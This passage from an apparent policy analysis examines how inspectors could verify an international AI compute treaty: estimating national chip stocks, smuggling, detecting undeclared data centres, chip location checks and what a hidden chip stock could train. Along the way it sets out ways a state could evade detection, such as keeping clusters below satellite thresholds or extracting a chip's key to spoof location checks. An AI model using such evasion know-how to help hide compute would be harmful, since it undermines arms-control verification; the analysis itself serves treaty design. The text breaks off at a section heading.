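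Huang (2026) gives Nvidia's position in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He says he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China. He says he did not think Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that the company is still investigating. He adds that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Huang did not give a number at the hearing. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), calls this the most important question and says that Huang could not or would not answer it. Nvidia had reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. McGuire concludes that investigators need the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which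 data centres. Treaty inspectors would need the same records from many countries.

### Chips that China makes itself

Chips that China makes for itself may not appear in any foreign records, unlike smuggled chips, which appear in an American company's sales figures.

Epoch attributes all AI chips made by Huawei, China's main supplier, to Chinese customers because it has found no sign of significant sales abroad. It estimates that China had officially acquired about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia by the end of 2025. Subtracting these from the 1.12 million leaves about 720,000, most of them from Huawei and some from the American company AMD. If Epoch's usual margin of about 1.5 times in either direction applies, the true figure could be from 480,000 to 1.08 million, a range of 600,000, which is nearly as large as the median estimate for all smuggling.

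Estimates of current output are hard to compare because they use different measures. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia sold 20 million H100-equivalents, an assumed round number, Huawei's output would be fewer than 800,000. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, by the data company WireScreen, gives a projection of about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for Huawei in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That would be 480,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, or 800,000 at $15,000. Inspectors would also have to convert those chips into H100-equivalents, using official specifications that may overstate their performance in practice.

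Epoch's sales data do not cover smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon, whose chips add to the total. The Federal Reserve (2026) takes its data on China's computing capacity from Epoch. These data include only verified systems, and the Federal Reserve treats them as lower bounds because so little information is public.

Epoch's newer database of chip imports, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, puts about 10 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 in China, compared with 5 per cent in Epoch's ownership data. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, since adding the median smuggling estimate of 660,000 to China's 1.12 million raises its share of the 20.2 million total to about 9 per cent. The figures also differ because the import database records where chips are, while the ownership database records who owns them.

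With access to Chinese factories, inspectors could calculate production from wafers, but they would need to know the yield, which is the share of processors that work. With invented figures for one factory:

- Processors printed: 20,000 wafers × 75 per wafer = 1.5 million
- Working processors at a yield of 40 per cent: 600,000
- Working processors at a yield of 50 per cent: 750,000

A factory could underreport its output by 150,000 processors, blame defects for the shortfall, and keep the processors in an undeclared reserve. In South Africa, engineers' old technical reports helped the IAEA settle a similar question about an enrichment plant's output. Chip factories study their defects closely, so they should have comparable reports.

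Some foreign records would still help. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory. As long as Chinese chips depend on that memory, inspectors could use the suppliers' records to estimate the most chips Huawei could finish, although they would have to allow for smuggled and stockpiled memory. Foreign chip factories may also have made processors for Chinese companies without knowing it. McGuire writes that American rules issued in November 2026 reimposed restrictions meant to keep Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. Any such orders would be in the factories' records, but under another customer's name.

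### Would a government know its own total?

A state may not know how many AI chips it has, contrary to the assumption made so far. Most AI chips belong to private owners, some of whom hide their purchases, whereas South Africa's nuclear material belonged to one state company.

The United States would have the easier task, despite having far more chips. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so a few requests would cover most of it. The remainder belongs to many smaller cloud companies and other firms. The five companies would still have to separate the chips they keep in the United States from those abroad. Some data centres also have several owners, each of which might assume that another had reported the chips. For example, outside investors share ownership of Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres.

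Some owners in China have worked hard to disguise what chips they have. According to financing filings that Grunewald cites, the AI company Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. The universities that Kondi identified bought their chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that had no relevant credentials.

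These buyers were mainly hiding from American investigators. The filings and procurement records are Chinese, and Chinese customs recorded the servers from Malaysia, so the Chinese government could probably find many of the chips if it tried. But some owners may have reasons to hide chips from Beijing too. China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, after the United States had allowed its export again, and a company that had evaded such a restriction would not want to report its chips.

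The American government may not know how many chips China has either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate, but treats this as far from certain. If neither government has a good figure, a false declaration could go unnoticed.

### How to tell whether the records are authentic

Laboratories dated paper and ink for South Africa, but this would not help with a chip company's records, which are mostly digital. Someone can copy or alter a database without leaving that kind of physical evidence. Governments would probably also take years to negotiate a chip treaty, which would give a state time to prepare false records that were consistent with each other.

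The best evidence would be records that the state never controlled. If a Chinese company bought 5,000 chips abroad, the seller, its bank, the shipping company and the exporting country's customs service should all have records of the sale. Inspectors could ask for these without telling the buyer which transactions they were checking. Copies that auditors or tax offices received before the negotiations began would be particularly useful. The Megaspeed audit shows the value of checking with third parties, since doubts about Nvidia's count arose partly because data centre operators contradicted it.

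Inspectors should also pick chips at random from the seller's list and trace them to the declared stock, because the seller's list can include chips that the state left out of its own. A few hundred chips would probably be enough to expose a 1 per cent shortfall, as with random checks of the state's list. A failed trace would not prove that the state had hidden the chip, because the owner might have lost it, scrapped it or sold it on, and the trail might end at a company that no longer exists.

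After matching chips once, inspectors would still need to find the same chips in the same place on a later visit. CNAS describes an order of 2,400 H100s so large that it triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch still lists the order among its smuggling cases.

For chips made domestically, inspectors would have to look for records that a factory needs for its own work and would find hard to falsify for years. Engineers use yield reports to find faults, and managers use them to plan orders. Purchases of spare parts and chemicals from abroad should rise and fall with the number of wafers, and the foreign suppliers would have their own copies of those orders. If a factory reported a yield of 40 per cent while its engineers had been writing to a foreign equipment maker about keeping it at 50 per cent, inspectors would have good reason to doubt the declaration.

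## Could inspectors find chips that nobody declared?

If records suggest that a state has 40,000 more chips than it declared, inspectors still have to find them. The chips could all be in one large data centre or spread across hundreds of small rooms, with some chips in boxes. The inspectors' chances of finding them depend mostly on how many are in one place and whether they are running.

### Satellite images and cooling equipment

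Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment, and much of it stands outdoors where satellites can photograph it. Nobody needs the state's permission to take such pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how this signal weakens as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other buildings with similar equipment |
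|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | A large share of all commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s is conspicuous because it needs only about 2,000 square metres but has the cooling equipment of a much bigger building. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. The chillers at a site with 1,000 H100s look like those of a hospital. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and nothing outside it looks unusual.

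The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the size at which satellite images become reliable.

The 10 MW figure rests on a single test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a tool for telling data centres from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

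Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could recognise half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites were in the sample, or how often the classifier mistook another building for a data centre. That error rate would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. If the country had a million buildings of the right size and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have to check about 1,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of hidden sites.

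Koopmanschap and Barten say that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have methods that published research does not cover. But the 10 MW figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Archived images would help, as they did at Yongbyon, where they showed what North Korea had later covered with earth.

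The largest cluster that satellites could miss will also grow as chips improve, because satellites detect heat-removal equipment rather than computing capacity. If newer chips did twice as much computing per watt as an H100, a 10 MW site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents, and satellites could miss a cluster nearly that large.

Aircraft and drones can photograph cooling equipment in finer detail and from the side. But they can photograph only the outside of a building, and they need access to the state's airspace.

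### Electricity records

A data centre uses nearly the same amount of electricity around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors could look for this steady use in electricity companies' records, but only if the companies and the state cooperated. The records also would not cover a site that generates its own power.

A steady load of 10 MW narrows the search but doesn't identify a data centre, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China and many that companies run for themselves. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW. A hidden cluster of around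 0.1 MW would also resemble ordinary electricity customers, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining electricity records with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of power. As an invented example, suppose each method wrongly flags 1 per cent of a million ordinary buildings, and their errors are independent. Either method alone would produce 10,000 false alarms, but both would wrongly flag only about 100 of the same buildings (1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01).

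That calculation assumes the two kinds of false alarm are independent, which is too optimistic. A cold-storage warehouse has large cooling equipment and draws power steadily, so both tests could easily flag it.

Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions can detect fans, compressors and computers, even underground. They have to be close to the building, so inspectors could use them to check a suspected site but not to search a country.

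### How much would random visits find?

Inspectors inside a building can look for servers and read the serial numbers on the chips, so they do not have to rely on its cooling equipment or electricity bill. But they need the state's permission to enter, and they can visit only a small share of the places where chips might be.

Suppose they make 300 visits a year, chosen at random from 30,000 candidate sites:

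- Chance of finding one hidden site: 300 ÷ 30,000 = 1 per cent
- Chance of finding at least one of ten hidden sites: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10 per cent
- Visits needed for an even chance of finding a single hidden site: 15,000

If the inspectors drew a new random sample every year, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding the single site within ten years.

A tip can greatly improve these odds. Suppose an informant names a district with 50 of the candidate sites, and the inspectors think the informant is 60 per cent likely to be right. Visiting all 50 gives them a 60 per cent chance of finding the hidden site. Spending the other 250 visits at random elsewhere adds only about a third of a percentage point (0.4 × 250 ÷ 29,950 ≈ 0.3 per cent).

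Even the 1 per cent is generous, because the figure of 30,000, the upper estimate for data centres above 0.1 MW, counts only buildings known to be data centres. If inspectors had to consider a million commercial buildings, 300 visits would give them a 0.03 per cent chance of visiting the right one. The calculation also assumes that they would recognise the site once inside, but the IAEA's visit to Building 500 at Yongbyon showed that this is not certain.

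Random visits are therefore much better suited to checking a state's own list than to finding sites that are not on it.

### Suppliers, staff and intelligence agencies

Suppliers are one source of tips. If a company has delivered servers or large chillers to an address where the state has declared no data centre, inspectors can ask about that building. They would need sales records, building permits and company filings, some of which they could get from other countries without the state's help.

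Such records often identify an owner without giving an address. Epoch AI traced most of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, it has located the data centres that house only about 15 per cent of them. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a fuller search should find more. Small sites would still be hard to find, because they generate fewer permits and invoices and attract less attention.

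People who work at a hidden site could also report it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents. Iraq, for example, admitted to its crash programme to build a bomb only after Hussein Kamel defected. Baker and colleagues are less sure, writing that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and that of interviews on how well those people can lie.

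The number of people probably falls with the size of the site. Suppose each employee has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the site in a given year, and each decides independently:

- With 200 employees: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent chance of at least one report
- With 20 employees: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 per cent

The employees would not decide independently. A government that can frighten one technician into silence can probably frighten most of the others, so the actual chance of a report could be much lower than 87 per cent, even at the larger site.

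Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer networks without the state's consent, and they have supplied many of the leads in nuclear cases. But their methods have limits with AI clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a training run's distinctive traffic passes between chips on the cluster's internal network, while its traffic with the outside world is modest and irregular.

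Intelligence also causes a political problem, because other treaty members may be unable to check it. North Korea objected to evidence from a hostile country's spies, and China or the United States would probably object too. An intelligence agency might also withhold information from inspectors to protect its source.

### Chips in storage

Chips stored in a warehouse produce no heat, use no electricity and send no data, so satellites, power records and intercepted communications are unlikely to reveal them. Inspectors would have to find them through sales records, a person who knew about them or a visit to the right building.

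A stored chip cannot train a model until somebody installs it in a building with power and cooling. If that building is new and larger than about 10 MW, satellites have a good chance of detecting it.

A declared data centre already has power and cooling, so satellite images would show nothing odd if it had an extra hall of chips. Inspectors would have to compare the equipment inside with the register. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared clusters inside known data centres as a separate problem from stand-alone clusters.

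### Should inspectors track chips or look for buildings?

Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to detect. They would rely mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain, since only a few companies make AI chips. They also worry about distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work together on one model.

Scher and Thiergart give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could take part in a large distributed run. If these were H100s, the site would use about 5 MW, which is less than satellite images are known to detect reliably. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and a satellite search could miss every site. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more dependable.

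Baker and colleagues put more faith in redundancy. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which would keep a record of what the chips do
2. Network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips
3. Sensors such as power meters, combined with reruns of some of the declared work
4. Whistleblower programmes
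5. Interviews with staff
6. National intelligence

The proposal would use satellite images and public information only as supplements, on the grounds that they are less robust. Because it concerns thousands of chips, it offers no assurance of finding a cluster of 17.

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. This is reasonable for checking how a company uses a declared cluster, but less so for finding a hidden one. A network tap or power meter can only monitor the cluster where it is installed. The first three layers could still help if inspectors had registered the chips earlier and could check that none had since been moved to an undeclared site. If a state hid a cluster before the agreement began, the search would depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of these are.

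Those three sources also overlap, and all of them may depend on the same few dozen people. If the sources were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 88 per cent (1 − 0.5^3). But if those few dozen people were loyal and well guarded, all three sources could fail together, and the chance would be closer to 50 per cent.

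Governments could set up the personnel layers with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

Baker and colleagues also note that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Koopmanschap and Barten think the weakest part is the search for hidden chips, especially if the treaty's limit keeps falling. They do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on that search, since progress may be easier on other parts of the system.

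Scher and Thiergart have the better argument about chips made after an agreement begins, because inspectors can track those from the factory. But tracking can't find chips that disappeared from the records years earlier, so inspectors would need informants and other leads to find them.

### Chips that report their own location

Tracking would be much easier if each chip could show where it was. The most promising method is a delay-based location check, also called ping-based location verification. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The server measures how long the reply took.

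No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

- Greatest possible distance = delay in milliseconds × 300 km ÷ 2
- If a chip replies to a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds: 4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 km
- Shortest possible delay from Beijing, about 4,500 km away: 2 × 4,500 ÷ 300 = 30 milliseconds

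A chip that replies in 4 milliseconds is therefore not in Beijing. A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route can also delay a message. Using several servers in different places narrows down where the chip could be.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommended this approach in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only version would probably be feasible and fairly cheap. IAPS also considered it harder to falsify than GPS, though less precise.

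The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a fuller assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise discussed with Tavenner in October 2026. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several ways for chips to report their location. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria.

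They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of those two methods. In every scenario, delay-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, and warns that delay-based checks have serious limitations.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in its declared building or in a warehouse across town.

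The signature is another weak point, because someone with physical access to the chip could extract its key and have another computer answer in its place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

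Nvidia has begun to use such checks. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It has not said when the requirement will start. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines signal delays with other server data and already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small fraction of the millions of AI chips in use.

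### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of location verification for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to counter smuggling to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

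In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the move as a new escalation in the rivalry with China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate's banking committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed. By 4 December the Act had not become law, and Congress had not yet published the final defence bill.

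*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism for AI chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Periodic on-site audits would qualify, as would a delay-based check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, presents audits as an option for data centres with no outside network connection.

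Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so chips could be moved before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, although the department could still require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

The law would be of limited use to a treaty's inspectors. It is meant to show whether exported chips have reached places where American rules forbid them, so it would not cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that Huawei makes in China. A treaty would need a similar system for both, run by someone both governments trusted.

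### Older chips and chips that never report

A chip that reports from its declared location helps to show that the declaration is correct. But inspectors cannot assess whether the declaration is complete without a separate list of the chips that should report, which is one reason IAPS suggests combining location checks with a registry.

Suppose manufacturers' records list a million chips with the necessary software, and 970,000 of them respond to a location check. The other 30,000 may be broken, in storage, on a network with no outside connection or in an undeclared cluster. Inspectors could not determine from the check which explanation applies to each chip, but they would have 30,000 serial numbers to ask about.

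Chips sold before the software was available do not provide even this clue. Nobody expects them to report, so a hidden chip's failure to do so is no more suspicious than that of a chip in a declared data centre whose owner has not updated it. Owners could install the software on some of these older chips, but someone who had deliberately kept chips off the register would have no reason to do so.

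## How much could a state do with the chips it left out?

The danger of a hidden stock of chips depends on what its owner can do with it before somebody finds it. The owner could train a new AI model or run copies of an existing one.

### From chips to training time

The usual measure of training is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of these per second. Real training is slower, because chips have to wait for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation is the share of the top speed that goes into useful work. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, 10,000 hidden H100s could do the following:

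- Useful speed: 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- In one day: 4 × 10^18 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: about 3 days
- Time to reach 10^25 FLOP: about 29 days
- Time to reach 10^27 FLOP: about 2,900 days, or 8 years

With 100,000 chips each time is a tenth as long, so 10^27 FLOP takes under 10 months.

An outside estimate gives a similar answer. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, 23 times a month. Epoch AI estimates that site's capacity at about 370,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 H100s would need about 49 days for one run, compared with 61 days in the calculation above, which uses Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

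The real time could still differ by a factor of about two. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, if the model can tolerate the lower precision. On the other hand, Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres draw only 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

The owner would also need chip time for experiments, which Epoch AI's training compute figures exclude because they cover only the final run. A state could run some of these experiments on declared chips, since Scher and colleagues would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored.

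### How large an omission each limit could tolerate

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the training limits in four proposed agreements. Three are familiar: Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The fourth is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table applies the calculation above to each limit:

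| Proposal | Banned above | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 9½ months | 80,000 |

A state that left 1,000 H100s off its declaration could break the lowest limit, in Scher and colleagues' draft, in a month. It would need about 79 years to break the highest, the 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, so inspectors could reasonably tolerate the omission under that limit but not under the lowest. Production and trade records are not precise enough even for the highest limit, because an error of 1 per cent could hide 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would reach 10^27 FLOP in under five months.

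Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster. *A Narrow Path* sets the cap at 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* sets it at 10^20, or about 100,000. A hidden cluster of 12,000 H100s would break the first cap as soon as it started running, but would need more than six years to break the limit on total training compute.

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training after a model's main training run. Their draft lets an owner keep 16 H100s outside the register. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only six months to reach 10^23. The chip limit is therefore much better at preventing the training of a banned new model than banned changes to an existing one.

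### Compared with today's models and data centres

The largest training runs are now close to the highest of these limits. According to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s would need almost eight years to perform that many.

It could match many other recent models much sooner. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take nine and a half months on 10,000 H100s. backslashN calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, because unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, if they are not already.

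Another user replied that the statement covers only most of the Claude models released this year, so the strongest may have used more. The hidden project would also need Anthropic's methods and training data, or equally good ones. But backslashN still seems right that a stock far too small to copy the largest run may be enough to train a model nearly as capable.

A hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be much smaller than the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the Colossus 2 data centre has 1.11 million H100-equivalents and will have 1.82 million in early 2027. At its present size and 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^27 FLOP in 26 days. The hidden stock would be 9 per cent of Colossus 2's present size, but larger than one of China's biggest AI data centres, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

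### Why a hidden stock loses value

An undeclared stock of chips falls behind the largest data centres as others install newer chips. In September 2024 the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 1, had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest known site has doubled every seven months since then, and expects it to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. An undeclared stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then have less than 3 per cent of the largest site's capacity.

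Older chips may fall behind even faster at running models. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference suggests that newer chips have improved more at this work than their FLOP figures indicate.

Falling behind matters most to a state that wants to win a race, and less if any model above a certain ability is dangerous, whoever has the most chips. Scher and colleagues make this argument, saying that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

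A hidden stock would also shrink as chips failed. At a made-up failure rate of 10 per cent a year, about 7,300 of 10,000 chips would still work after three years. The owner of a declared cluster could order replacements, but the owner of a hidden one would have to get them past the system that tracks new chips. That owner could instead set aside spares at the start, which would make the working cluster smaller, or leave the chips switched off until they were needed.

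Skilled staff could be harder to replace than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. If a few dozen of them stopped publishing and left their usual employers, inspectors might notice.

### Why it can gain value

Better algorithms work in the opposite direction. Epoch AI also estimates a threefold yearly fall in the computing needed for a given result, with a range of twofold to sixfold. Combining that with the invented failure rate gives the number of chips that would have been needed at the start to do the same work:

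- After one year: 9,000 working chips × 3 = 27,000
- After two years: 8,100 × 9 ≈ 73,000
- After three years: 7,290 × 27 ≈ 197,000

Even at the low end of Epoch's range, the figure after three years is about 58,000. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed by as much as several years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. This is one reason their draft would ban much AI research as well as large training runs.

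A successful research ban would slow this gain, but it would also make very long training runs more attractive. Normally a developer has a reason to keep runs short, because a run that starts later can use better methods and chips. If progress multiplies the value of a day's computing by g each year, the most productive run before a fixed deadline lasts 1 ÷ ln g years. Epoch's estimates are threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for the computing that a given sum buys:

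- Normal developer: g = 3 × 1.35 = 4.05, so 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months
- Hidden cluster that cannot buy new chips: g = 3, so 1 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.91 years, or 11 months
- The same cluster if a treaty slows algorithmic progress to 1.2-fold a year: 1 ÷ ln 1.2 ≈ 5.5 years

The first result matches Epoch's estimate of the longest worthwhile run. In the last case, 10,000 H100s could reach about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, minus any computation lost to failures. A patient state could therefore come close to the compute used in today's largest runs with a fairly modest stock of chips, but its staff would have to keep the secret for more than five years.

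A treaty would also stop the cheating state's competitors from moving ahead. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so without a treaty a training run of 10^26 FLOP would soon be ordinary. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would be 100 times the legal maximum. But if everyone could go on using older models that took 10^27 FLOP to train, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP might add little, unless it used better methods or started from one of those models.

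Training across several sites would make a scattered stock more useful. *Data Centers 2026*, a trade newsletter, describes training across multiple buildings and campuses as a growing focus for the industry, citing Google's groups of campuses around Omaha and Columbus. If slow links reduced the efficiency of 20 hidden sites, each with 5,000 H100s, by a fifth, the sites would together reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year instead of nine and a half months. But the traffic between chips would have to leave the buildings, which might give intelligence agencies something to look for.

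### Hidden plutonium keeps its value

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a hidden stock loses only about 0.14 per cent of its plutonium-239 in half a century. The owner can purify the stock again to remove the americium that builds up. If North Korea hid 8 kg of plutonium in 1992, it still has one significant quantity, whatever other countries have built since.

The value of hidden chips can rise or fall, so inspectors would have to keep revising how large an omission they could tolerate. They would have more time to detect the misuse of chips than of plutonium. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components within days, whereas a large training run needs months of electricity and staff, during which someone may notice it. Inspectors would lose that extra time if the limit on training runs were so low that a banned run also took only days.

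### Running a model instead of training one

A state that already has a capable model may not need to train another. It could use hidden chips to run copies of that model for work that inspectors would not allow on declared chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the chips don't all have to work together. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry a model's input and output text, but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Small, separate groups of hidden chips are therefore much better suited to running models than to training them.

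A small group of chips can hold a very large model. The 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte.

The number of copies that chips can run depends on the model. With invented but plausible figures:

- Parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one): 100 billion
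- Work per token, at two operations per parameter: 2 × 10^11 FLOP
- Output of one H100 at 10 per cent utilisation: 10^14 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 500 tokens per second
- Agents per H100, if each needs 50 tokens per second: 10

On these figures, 1,000 hidden H100s could run 10,000 agents, or more if the models were smaller. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they ran on cheap models. If recent trends continue, the world will have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which works out to about 40 agents for each.

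For some purposes, even 1,000 chips would be more than enough. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Ruling out every hidden cluster above 10,000 H100s would do almost nothing to prevent such attacks.

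Most uses of hidden copies would be less worrying, because a state with a large declared stock could already run millions of agents legally. Scher and colleagues' draft mainly controls training, to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. They say an agreement would also have to control the use of any model that could do catastrophic harm just by running, and that this would require more invasive measures. They would apply the same rule to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because its copies could make up for a shortage of chips by finding more efficient algorithms.

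## Which treaty terms would make a false declaration harder to sustain?

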